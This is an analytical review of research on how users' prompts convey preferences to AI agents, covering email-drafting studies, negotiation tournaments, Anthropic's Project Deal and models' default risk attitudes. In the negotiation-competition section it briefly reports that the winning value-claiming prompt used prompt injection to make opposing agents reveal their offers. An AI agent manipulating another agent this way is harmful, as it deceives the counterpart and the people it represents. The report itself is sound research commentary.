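Suppose a traveller gives 30% of the weight to price and 70% to journey time, but tells the agent the reverse. Each flight has a score out of ten for both, with higher scores for cheaper and shorter flights. If one flight scores 8 for price and 7 for time and another scores 5 and 4, the first wins under either set of weights, so the mistake does no harm. But if one flight scores 9 for price and 2 for time and another scores 4 and 8, their totals are 4.1 and 6.8 under the traveller's real weights. Under the stated weights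 they are 6.9 and 5.2, so the agent books the wrong flight.

An agent that searches well will face many choices in which inaccurate weights do harm. Once it has discarded every flight that is both more expensive and slower than another, the remaining flights all trade price against time. A user's stated weights can therefore look accurate in a test full of easy comparisons, where one flight is both cheaper and faster, and still lead the agent to book the wrong flight.

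A questionnaire also gives respondents a list of attributes to think about, while a prompt starts as an empty box. Srinivasan and Park's results show that people can give useful answers about attributes put in front of them, but not that they would have mentioned those attributes without being asked.

### A test with AI writing help

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for a task people might give to an AI system. Fifty people who regularly handled email at work imagined being a project manager at a technology company. The researchers used GPT-5 to write 16 email scenarios, one for each combination of four features: urgent or not, high or low effort, important or less important sender, and routine or novel request. In an urgent, low-effort scenario, a director wants updated percentages on a slide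 for a call in an hour. In a high-effort scenario with no urgency, the chief legal officer wants a comprehensive transition plan by the end of next month.

Each participant saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose which email in each pair they would rather have an AI draft. They then ranked the four features by importance. Lai and colleagues used the 750 choices and the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how strongly participants preferred each scenario. In this model, the probability of choosing scenario i over scenario j is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), where π is the strength of preference for a scenario.

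Effort correlated with these strengths at 0.597, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet on average, participants ranked urgency as the most important feature. An agent that followed the prompt "draft replies to my urgent emails" would leave the user to write the legal transition plan, although participants tended to want help with demanding emails like that one.

Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with averages of 2.06 and 2.18, where 1 is the most important and 4 the least. The estimate for urgency is also imprecise because it comes from only 16 scenarios, so a correlation needs to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. Urgency could also have mattered in a way that doesn't show up in an average. Participants seemed to want help with urgent emails more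 when the emails were routine than when they were novel, though this interaction was not significant.

To find out what the mismatch would cost, the researchers tested three simple rules for predicting which email a participant would choose.

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of request | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
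| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The rankings predicted choices slightly less well than a rule that ignored what participants had said. But the gap between the best and worst rules is only 3.6 percentage points, or 27 of the 750 choices. The choice-based weights also had an unfair advantage, since they were derived from the same choices they then predicted. Part of the gap remained in a fairer test, where a machine-learning model correctly predicted 60.5% of choices held back from its training, significantly more than the rankings did. However, the 40% and 30% weights exaggerate the difference between two features that participants had ranked almost equally.

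All three rules apply one set of weights to everyone, so they don't show how well each person's own statement would have served them. Lai and colleagues separately correlated each participant's ranking with their choices. The correlation was only 0.09 for people comfortable with AI and −0.55 for those least comfortable. However, fifteen choices give only a noisy estimate of one person's priorities, and noise makes a real correlation look weaker.

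Participants also explained their choices in writing, mentioning urgency in 20.3% of their reasons for individual choices and in 66% of their accounts at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgency came up more often at the end because urgent emails are stressful and so come to mind easily, and because needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. A simpler explanation for much of the increase is that the final accounts covered more themes, averaging 2.82 each compared with 1.03 for the earlier reasons. As a share of all themes mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20% to 23%.

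### Preferences that have not formed

Comparing people's statements with their choices assumes that both reflect an existing preference. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that how they are asked affects the preference they form.

Much of the evidence comes from lotteries. Suppose one lottery offers an 8-in-9 chance of winning $4 and another a 1-in-9 chance of winning $40. Many people choose the first when asked to pick one, but set a higher selling price on the second. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws people's attention to the prizes, which are also in dollars, while people choosing directly give more weight to the chance of winning.

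Asking people to write a prompt is another way to elicit their preferences, and it could affect the preferences they express. Someone might readily write "I like a chance at a big prize" but become more cautious when looking at two actual lotteries. If so, a low match rate between prompts and choices does not prove that the prompt reflected what the person wanted less faithfully than the choices did.

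Explaining a preference can also change it. For *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked from 1st to 44th. Some students only rated the jams, while others first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The ratings of students who gave no reasons correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.11 for those who gave reasons. In another experiment, students who analysed their reasons before choosing college courses made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

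Wilson and Schooler propose that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their preferences to match. For example, someone who enjoyed a jam may write that it is chunky, decide that chunkiness is bad, and lower its rating.

Students who disagree with experts about jam are not necessarily wrong, so this evidence leaves some doubt about whether explaining their reasons made their choices worse for them. A later experiment, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson et al., 1993), measured students' own satisfaction instead. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had explained their reasons before choosing were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later.

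Jams and posters are matters of taste, and people have few words for what they like about them. Flights have prices, departure times and layovers, which are easy to name, so writing down preferences about flights probably harms the choice less. A family describing its ideal home is more like the jam tasters, and writing the description might lead them to favour a third bedroom over the light in the kitchen.

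*Position* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of unformed preferences to AI systems. It describes "Fantasia interactions", in which a system treats a prompt as a complete statement of intent and makes decisions the user has not yet made. The name comes from the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water, falls asleep, and wakes to a flood because the broom has not stopped. In one example, someone asks for an essay while still working out what to say. The system writes a polished draft, which means it decides the structure, tone and argument.

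People may write prompts too early for several reasons. Planning takes effort now and its benefits come later, whereas a prompt brings an immediate result. Users may also expect a fluent system to work out missing goals. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't express it. When the system responds with something finished, the user may have to redo it, may feel satisfied with an answer that doesn't serve their longer-term interests, or may fixate on the first version and stop considering others.

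Jo and colleagues mainly criticize existing methods for treating the user's intent as fixed but hidden, and the system's job as uncovering it. A system cannot uncover an intent that the user has not yet formed. They argue that it should instead work out how far the user has got with the task and leave the early decisions to the user.

Their paper is an argument based on earlier research rather than a new experiment with users, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. Its examples also combine different problems. A student who asks an AI system to solve a problem set may clearly want to finish the homework, but that preference conflicts with another, to learn the material. An agent would need a better reason to override the request than that the student is undecided.

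An early draft can also help people decide what they want. Someone who could not have described the essay they wanted may see at once that a draft is too formal. Whether a draft informs or anchors their preference probably depends on how easily they can reject it. A paragraph is easy to discard, but an agent that has already bought a non-refundable ticket gives the traveller little opportunity to learn what they prefer.

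### Knowing and leaving out

People may also leave out details that they have in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models perform when a user reveals a task piece by piece, reports that people who received complete instructions and passed them on through a chat revealed everything only 34% of the time.

The figure comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which tested people on questions with correct answers, not on stating their preferences. Chang and colleagues recruited 650 online workers to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and paid a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer. For nine of the questions, participants had to consult a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The question stayed on the screen, but participants could not copy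 and paste it.

The researchers wanted to know how often these conversations resembled the standard way of testing a model, which gives it the whole question. The 34% includes only conversations in which the participant's first substantive message was a near-exact rephrasing of the question, the chatbot gave an answer, and the participant submitted that answer. It excludes participants who typed out the whole question but rejected the chatbot's answer, and those who supplied the details over several messages. The share who conveyed everything is therefore at least 34%, barring errors by GPT-4o, which classified the conversations, and could be considerably higher.

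Some participants also had good reason to write less. Someone who understood most of a problem might ask only about the step that puzzled them. Participants were instructed to answer the question with the chatbot's help, but nobody asked them to give the chatbot the question's full text.

The experiment nevertheless provides good evidence that leaving information out of a prompt can lead to worse results. The content participants needed to convey was on the screen, so they did not need any insight into their own minds. GPT-4o answered 85% of the high-school mathematics questions correctly when given their full text. Participants who went straight to the same model for help got 70% right, which was still much better than the 41% people got alone.

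Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right by itself. The model had given the participant the correct answer in only 36% of them. In 69%, the participant's first message was not a near-exact rephrasing of the question. Participants often asked something related but ambiguous, for example by leaving out critical information from a mathematics problem. A preference is harder to convey than a question on a screen, because the writer has no text to check the prompt against.

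What people leave out depends partly on how they imagine the reader. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people with little prompting experience try to improve a cooking chatbot by rewriting its instructions. The participants experimented haphazardly, drew broad conclusions from single successes or failures, and expected the chatbot to take instructions much as a person would. The chatbot ran on an early model that followed instructions far less reliably than current ones. People also differ in how well they instruct agents, so the study is more useful as history than as an estimate of what users do now.

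More experienced users may instead expect too little of the reader. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 16 software engineers, researchers and designers who used AI extensively. Each participant chose a project that would take several months and described it once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. They had 20 minutes for each description, and the order varied between participants. The descriptions averaged 175 words for the colleague and 346 for the AI system.

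Every participant gave the AI system detailed instructions about what to produce, and half told it where to look for information. One participant, who was planning a home renovation, listed the city's building and planning departments as sources. He would have left the list out for a human expert because, he said, "I hired them because they know where to go". Another worried that an AI system asked to use a database would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple.

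These professionals could evidently say more when they thought the reader needed it. So they knew at least some of what was missing from the shorter description, and left it out because they trusted a colleague to fill it in. A user who trusts an agent in the same way will write a short prompt.

But participants also mentioned details they had not worked out for themselves, which a longer prompt cannot supply. One said that people often start without a clear picture of what they want, and another expected a good colleague to uncover requirements that were "unspoken and probably unexplored".

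The extra length also doesn't show how much an AI system needs. Participants wanted to spare a colleague's attention but saw no need to spare an AI system's, so they may have included material for the AI system simply because they had no reason to cut it. Petridis and colleagues did not have anyone carry out the projects, so nobody knows whether the extra 171 words would have produced better work.

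## Written instructions in negotiation experiments

Bargaining experiments can measure the difference between two prompts in money, because the experimenter gives everyone the same goal and pays them according to how well their agents do. If two people's agents use the same model to sell the same car and one regularly gets a higher price, the likely cause is the difference in their prompts. Choices between lotteries, which Ellis and Huang used, don't allow this comparison, because people with different attitudes to risk should have agents that choose differently.

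Researchers call these assigned goals induced values. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a study of people bargaining with AI help, uses them because they provide an objective standard of performance. But they also remove much of what makes a prompt hard to write. The experimenter tells participants what they want, so they only have to turn that goal into instructions that work.

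Paying everyone for the same goal doesn't completely remove the influence of personal tastes. Tough instructions may win better terms but may also end in no deal, so a cautious person might write softer ones. Someone who dislikes taking advantage of a stranger might accept an even split and a smaller bonus. Averaging the bonus over many negotiations reduces the effect of caution but not of a taste for fairness.

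### The used-car experiment

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked each participant to instruct two agents, one to buy a used car and one to sell it. Their slides describe the car as a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Both sides therefore gain from any price in between, and the $4,000 gap is the surplus they divide. At a price p:

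Seller's surplus = p − 18,000

Buyer's surplus = 22,000 − p

If the agents failed to agree, both sides got a surplus of zero. The bonus was the average of a participant's surpluses as buyer and seller, divided by 1,000. Someone whose buyer paid $19,500 and whose seller got $20,500 would have a surplus of $2,500 in each role and a bonus of $2.50. Since every deal divided the same $4,000, the average bonus across all participants could not exceed $2, and anyone who earned more did so at other participants' expense.

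The instructions had to be a "strategic playbook" that would work in varied situations. Participants saw good and bad examples, wrote their playbooks, and could then simulate negotiations and revise as often as they wanted before submitting. For comparison, Imas, Lee and Misra also had people bargain with each other in real time over the same car. Each person played only one role, and the negotiation ended when the two agreed or ran out of rounds.

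Imas, Lee and Misra found that outcomes were, if anything, more dispersed when AI agents bargained than when people bargained for themselves, even though the agents all used the same model to pursue the same goal. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary of the study by a company that sells simulated shoppers, reports that the variance of outcomes was 16.5% higher with agents, based on 299 participants with agents and 304 without. Because variance is in squared units, this corresponds to a standard deviation only about 8% larger.

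The kinds of deals reached seem to have changed more than the overall spread. According to eLLMo, about 35% of deals between people split the surplus exactly in half, compared with about 14% of deals between agents. A buyer may feel embarrassed to demand more than half face to face, but an agent doesn't, so it has less reason to stop at an even split unless its prompt asks for one.

### What explained the differences

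Each agent bargained with many others, so Imas, Lee and Misra could separate an agent's usual performance from the luck of whom it met. A standard way to do this is to estimate an effect for each buyer and each seller:

Share of surplus = overall average + buyer effect + seller effect + remainder

The remainder includes randomness in the model, which can produce different negotiations from identical prompts, and any effects specific to one pairing of buyer and seller. eLLMo reports that the buyer and seller effects together accounted for about 73% of the variation. If the prompts had made no difference, nearly all of the variation would have been in the remainder.

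This figure measures the influence of the author's identity only in a limited sense. Each person wrote one playbook for each role, so a person's effect is just the average performance of their playbook. The figure would have been the same if the researchers had shuffled the names on the playbooks before the tournament.

According to the slides, the text of the instructions explained 63% of the variation in outcomes. Imas, Lee and Misra calculated this by converting the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Long embeddings can fit a few hundred playbooks partly by chance, so this kind of result is most convincing when it holds for playbooks left out of the fitting.

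Participants' characteristics explained about 16.9%. eLLMo lists these as demographics, personality, attitudes to risk and delay, behaviour in economic games, negotiating experience and score on a cognitive reflection test. The agents had no access to this information, so it could affect the result only through what people wrote. The 16.9% and the 63% therefore overlap and can't be added.

Some traits had different effects when people bargained in person than when their agents bargained for them. eLLMo reports that women selling the car in person did worse than men, while selling agents instructed by women did better than those instructed by men. A person's record as a negotiator may therefore be a poor guide to how well their agent will do.

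Imas, Lee and Misra use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own objective effectively. They found that it varied significantly between people and that individual characteristics predicted it. eLLMo instead uses the term for the 83% of variation that measured characteristics did not explain. That remainder could include fluency, but it also includes randomness in the model and everything else the researchers didn't measure.

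Even in its original sense, machine fluency covers at least two skills, and a participant may be stronger in one than the other. The first is knowing how to bargain, for example that a buyer should open low and concede slowly. The second is knowing how a model responds to instructions. Both can raise the participant's bonus, but only the second would help someone tell an agent which flights they like.

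The slides treat the prompt as an incomplete contract. This creates a risk, called "specification hazard", when the agent's own objective can't be observed. A principal can't pay a language model to try harder, so the outcome depends on whether the agent is aligned with the principal, who can only use words to align it. eLLMo gives the example of a seller's agent that is told to "get the best deal possible" and might take this to mean avoiding conflict or finishing quickly.

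*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of agents negotiating consumer purchases, reports that buyer agents with large budgets compromised more readily, even though they were instructed to get the lowest possible price. Someone who gives an agent a generous limit just to be safe may therefore pay more.

### A competition to write the best prompt

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition to study which instructions do well. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries through LinkedIn and negotiation courses. All the agents used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other agent, for about 120,000 negotiations in total.

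Participants first practised on the sale of a used lamp. The organisers then ran their prompts on a new scenario, the sale of a used table, so that participants could see whether their instructions worked only for lamps. Participants had five more days to practise and revise before the final round, which covered the sale of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer. The rental and the job involved several issues, so the two sides could create value by trading concessions. For example, a landlord might accept a lower rent in return for a longer lease.

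Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness). Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often. When agents reached a deal, those with warmer prompts claimed less of the value and those with more dominant prompts claimed more.

A warm agent can gain more on average than a cold one despite getting worse terms, if it reaches enough additional deals. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations and gets 45% of the surplus each time, while a cold one reaches a deal in 70% and gets 55%. The warm agent averages 40.5% of the available surplus and the cold one 38.5%. The cold agent would come out ahead if it reached a deal in 75% of its negotiations.

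These results are correlational because people chose how to write their prompts. People who wrote warm prompts may also have written more clearly or planned better, and the main analysis adjusts only for dominance. Still, how people told their agents to behave was associated with measurable differences in results, even though every agent used the same model.

Two of the most successful prompts worked largely because they used techniques for controlling a language model. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that the other agent's model would follow. It got opponents to reveal what they might offer, then answered any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?" The prompt's author worked for a company that specialises in AI negotiation.

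The prompt with the best combined results told its agent to reason step by step before negotiating. The agent had to analyse its role, the value of each item, the range of acceptable prices, the other side's priorities and several possible strategies, and keep this analysis from its opponents. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. Much of this advantage may have since disappeared, because many newer models reason before answering even when not told to.

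The scoring also affected which prompt looked best. Rankings counted both the value an agent claimed and the impression it left on its opponents, and the agent that used prompt injection was in the bottom 4% for impression. The headline of MIT Sloan's press release, *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, fits the overall ranking better than the contest for value. In the used-car experiment, which paid only for surplus, an exploitative prompt might have earned its author a large bonus.

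### An office market run by agents

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, got a different result when it let agents trade its employees' belongings. For *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes. Anthropic used each person's answers to set up a prompt for their agent and gave everyone a budget of $100.

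The agents posted listings on the company's Slack, haggled and closed deals without human intervention. More than 500 items were listed in the market whose deals were honored, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods. They rated the deals at around 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

Unlike the people trading an imaginary Camry, these participants had their own tastes, which their agents had to act on. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste well, but it either hadn't learned that he had one or hadn't taken this into account.

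Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market to compare two of its models. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants learned of this difference only after completing a survey about all four sets of results.

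People with Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one comparison, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically (4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so some may have noticed the disadvantage, but it wasn't obvious to most of them.

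Instructions about bargaining style had no statistically significant effect. Some people asked their agents to be friendly, while others gave instructions like "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave aggressive instructions were not significantly more likely to sell their items, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Adjusting for asking price reduced the difference to about $1, which was not significant.

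The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it described a toy dog for sale as its companion through drought and dust storms.

### Why the results differ

Anthropic acknowledges that its finding about instructions is in some tension with *Agentic Interactions*. Part of the explanation may be how much the instructions specified. A playbook can set an opening offer, the size of each concession and when to walk away. "Negotiate hard" leaves these choices to the model, which probably has a default way of bargaining hard.

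The most specific instructions in Project Deal were the prices. Anthropic adjusted for asking prices because people who asked for more may have owned better things. But a higher asking price can also raise the final price by starting the negotiation higher, so the adjustment may have removed some of the effect of people's instructions along with differences in the quality of their goods.

The people in Project Deal also didn't write their agents' prompts themselves. Claude asked everyone about the same topics and followed up on their answers, which gave them less opportunity to leave out something important. In the used-car experiment, anything a participant forgot stayed out of the playbook unless they noticed the problem in a test run. Some of the variation there may have come from bad prompts that an interview would have improved. (A later section considers interviews as a way of gathering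 preferences.)

In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from an agent whose prompt the researchers had designed. Depending on the game, the agent could suggest trades, comment on the person's own proposals or act alone. The agent's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own, but people who kept control often changed or ignored them. Groups gained significantly only when the agent could act alone, although only 19% of participants preferred that arrangement.

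If user input can do harm, then large differences between playbooks don't prove that a good playbook adds much. The best playbooks might do only slightly better than a bare instruction to maximise surplus, while the worst do much worse. An agent given only that instruction would be a useful baseline, much as an agent that knows nothing about the person is a useful baseline for match rates.

Rehearsal could also have made instructions more effective. Someone who wrote "never go above $19,000" in the used-car experiment could watch the agent walk away from profitable deals and then raise the limit. The employees in Project Deal could not see how their agents interpreted "hard" before the market opened. But rehearsal might widen the differences between people. Imas, Lee and Misra argue that iteration ties an agent's behaviour more closely to its author's traits, since each person keeps revising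 according to their own judgment. A participant who thinks an even split is a good result will stop revising sooner than one who doesn't.

The experiments also seem to disagree about models. The gains in Project Deal came from having a stronger model than someone else, but Imas, Lee and Misra report in their slides that better models made "not much of a difference". These findings are compatible if both sides in the latter experiment had access to the better model, since their advantages can cancel out. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article about the consumer-purchase study, similarly reports that sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally capable agents.

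Project Deal was also much better suited to detecting the effect of a model than of an instruction. Anthropic assigned the models at random and could compare the same person's results with each one. But participants chose their own bargaining styles, so Anthropic had to compare people who chose an aggressive style with everyone else, and there were only 69 participants.

The estimates for aggressive instructions are correspondingly imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more (p = 0.778), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. The data are therefore consistent with instructions having no effect on what buyers paid, or with an effect as large as the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus. For the chance of selling an item, the interval runs from about 8 percentage points lower to 18 points higher. The adjusted effect on sellers' prices is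 more precise, with an interval from about −$0.80 to $2.70, so aggressive sellers are unlikely to have gained much beyond the benefit of their higher asking prices.

The participants may also have been unusually similar. They were volunteers from a company that builds language models, so most probably knew how to instruct one. They were trading with colleagues for small sums, and one told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". In a market of strangers with more money at stake, people might gain more by bargaining hard and lose more by writing poor instructions.

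Anthropic sells more capable models, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that they get users better deals. Its finding that customers might not notice the difference does less to serve that interest. eLLMo has the opposite interest because it sells carefully written descriptions of simulated shoppers, and it concludes from *Agentic Interactions* that the author of a prompt matters more than the model. These interests don't make either company's figures wrong. The experiments behind the figures measured different things, since all participants in the used-car tournament had the same model and no participants in Project Deal had a playbook.

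## How agents fill in preferences the prompt leaves out

A prompt such as "negotiate hard" or "the cheapest flight" leaves the agent to choose among options that the principal would allow but not like equally, and the agent's defaults decide which one it picks. (The next section deals with actions the principal has not authorised at all.)

### Where defaults come from

Some defaults come from the human writing that developers train a language model on. People who write about long layovers mostly complain about them, so the model will tend to treat a long layover as a drawback even if the user hasn't mentioned layovers.

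Developers then adjust the model through preference training. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and developers fit a second model that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. They train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure favours the majority. If 70% of people prefer a nonstop flight to a cheaper one with a connection, the nonstop flight gets the higher score, and a model that maximises the score will recommend it every time rather than 70% of the time.

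A company that builds a product on the model can add its own defaults in a system prompt, which the harness places before the user's prompt. For example, a travel site might tell its agent to show refundable fares first. The harness may also give the model the user's profile, past conversations or access to their email. If two people type the same words into the same product, only this information about the user can give them different defaults.

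Some developers also publish guidance on how a model should fill gaps. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to find the most plausible reading of what a person wants, including their immediate desires, their final goals and their "background desiderata", the unstated standards an answer should meet. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could take the request too literally. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably has the final goal of working code, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. An unstated standard might be that the code stays in the same programming language. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what people "really" want.

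This guidance describes how to interpret a request but doesn't supply the preferences the request leaves out. The most plausible reading of a short request is usually what most people would mean by it, so a model that follows the guidance well will still tend to suit a typical user best.

### Typical and unusual principals

Suppose a share q of travellers prefers a nonstop flight, the rest prefer a cheaper connection, and nobody mentions it. An agent that always books the nonstop flight has an average match rate of q. An agent that chooses at random in the same proportions has an average match rate of

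q² + (1 − q)²

If q is 0.7, these rates are 70% and 58%. The fixed default does better on average, but it is wrong for the same 30% of travellers every time.

Few people are typical in every respect. If a task leaves ten points open and the agent's default on each suits 80% of people, the average person gets what they want on eight of them. But if tastes on the ten points are independent, only about 11% of people (0.8¹⁰) get what they want on all ten. The true share may be higher, because someone with one unusual taste may be more likely to have others.

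Good defaults let most people write very little. Someone who disagrees with the agent's defaults on two points out of ten has to mention only those two. But, like the student in the rational speech act example, they need to know what the agent would otherwise do.

In their lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang found that the people who seemed to benefit most from showing the agent their past choices were those whose choices departed furthest from expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk. This may be because the agent's defaults resemble what the theory predicts, so people who choose differently have more to correct.

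### Requirements nobody stated

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt omits. It studied prompts that developers write for applications, where one prompt has to work for many users. The three tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions.

For each task, the researchers compiled 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. GPT-4o extracted some from existing prompts and suggested others based on likely failures and on mistakes in models' answers. Three people reviewed the candidates, and the researchers kept those that at least one reviewer considered important. Each prompt included ten of the 20. The researchers rotated which ten, so they could compare how often a model met the same requirement when the prompt included it and when it didn't.

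In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as beginning with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as the weather warning. Leaving a requirement out reduced compliance by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and by as much as 93.1 points.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models do well on format requirements because these are nearly universal, so developers have already trained models to meet them. A limit on layovers is more like the weather warning, because it matters only when the cheapest flight has a long layover, and users may not think of it until then.

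The 41.1% figure depends heavily on the list of requirements. It would have been lower if the list had included only requirements that models tend to miss, and higher if it had consisted of ordinary good manners. The comparison between stated and unstated requirements is more informative because it uses the same list for both.

Defaults were also less stable than stated requirements. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3, an open model from Meta. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce answers that were easy to skim. A developer relying on the old default would have got different answers from the same prompt.

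Stating every preference also has a drawback, because models meet requirements less often when a prompt contains many of them. Models met a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average. When the prompt contained 19 requirements, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but the models failed to meet others for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points.

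These losses are smaller on average than the 22.6 points lost by leaving a requirement out, so it still makes sense to state a requirement the model would otherwise miss. Stating what it would do anyway is wasteful. Yang and colleagues tested an automated search for the best subset of requirements to include in a prompt for Llama 3.3. The selected subsets raised average compliance with the full list by 3.8% compared with prompts that stated 19 requirements, and made the prompts more than 40% shorter. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

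### Default attitudes to risk

How much risk an investor should take is a matter of preference, so a reader can't check it the way they can check whether travel advice includes a weather warning. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied what models choose when a prompt leaves out this kind of preference. They asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described only by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the return is likely to vary. The prompt contained nothing about the investor's goals or attitude to risk.

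The models had to answer with a single letter, A or B. A language model gives every possible next word or symbol a score and converts these scores into probabilities. For seven models with publicly available weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for A and B directly. For five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they estimated the probabilities mainly by asking the same question many times. They also presented each pair of portfolios in both orders to separate the model's preference from any tendency to favour the first option.

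They then fitted a simple formula for the value V of a portfolio to each model:

V = μ − β × (μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means the model is averse to risk, and a larger β means it will give up more return to avoid risk. All 12 models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Mistral's Ministral 3.

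Even models from the same company could differ enough to change a decision. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, while a safer one has 6% and 10%. GPT-4o's β of 0.007 gives them values of 3.0 and 5.0, so it leans towards the safer portfolio. GPT-4o mini's β of 0.004 gives them values of 6.0 and 5.5, so it leans towards the riskier one. A person who delegated this choice without mentioning risk could get a different investment by switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini.

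The models' choices were mostly consistent when the portfolios clearly differed. Every model favoured a portfolio that was better on both return and risk. If a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it usually preferred the first to the third as well. Eleven of the 12 models did so at least 95.7% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85.7% of the time.

Consistent rankings also appear outside finance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports on seven models that chose between pairs of outcomes about religion, animals, countries or policy. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the rest on average. But the title refers to a gap between what models prefer in such tests and how they behave, so a consistent ranking may not show what a model would do as an agent.

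Irrelevant details influenced the models Buchanan and Foster tested. Most models strongly favoured one letter label even when the two portfolios were identical. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. Llama 3.1 8B was the least affected and Gemma 4 was the most affected.

An option's position could also decide real choices. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same position after they swapped the two portfolios. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14.0% of comparisons where the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42.0% where the portfolios were about equally good by the model's own standards. Options that are nearly tied for the model may differ greatly for the principal, so the order of the search results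 could decide something the principal cares about.

Changing the wording had a large effect on some models. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the full sentences with a compact list of the same numbers, Ministral 3's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. Gemma 4's barely changed. "Innate" is therefore too strong a word for some models' risk attitudes, because they depend on how the question is laid out.

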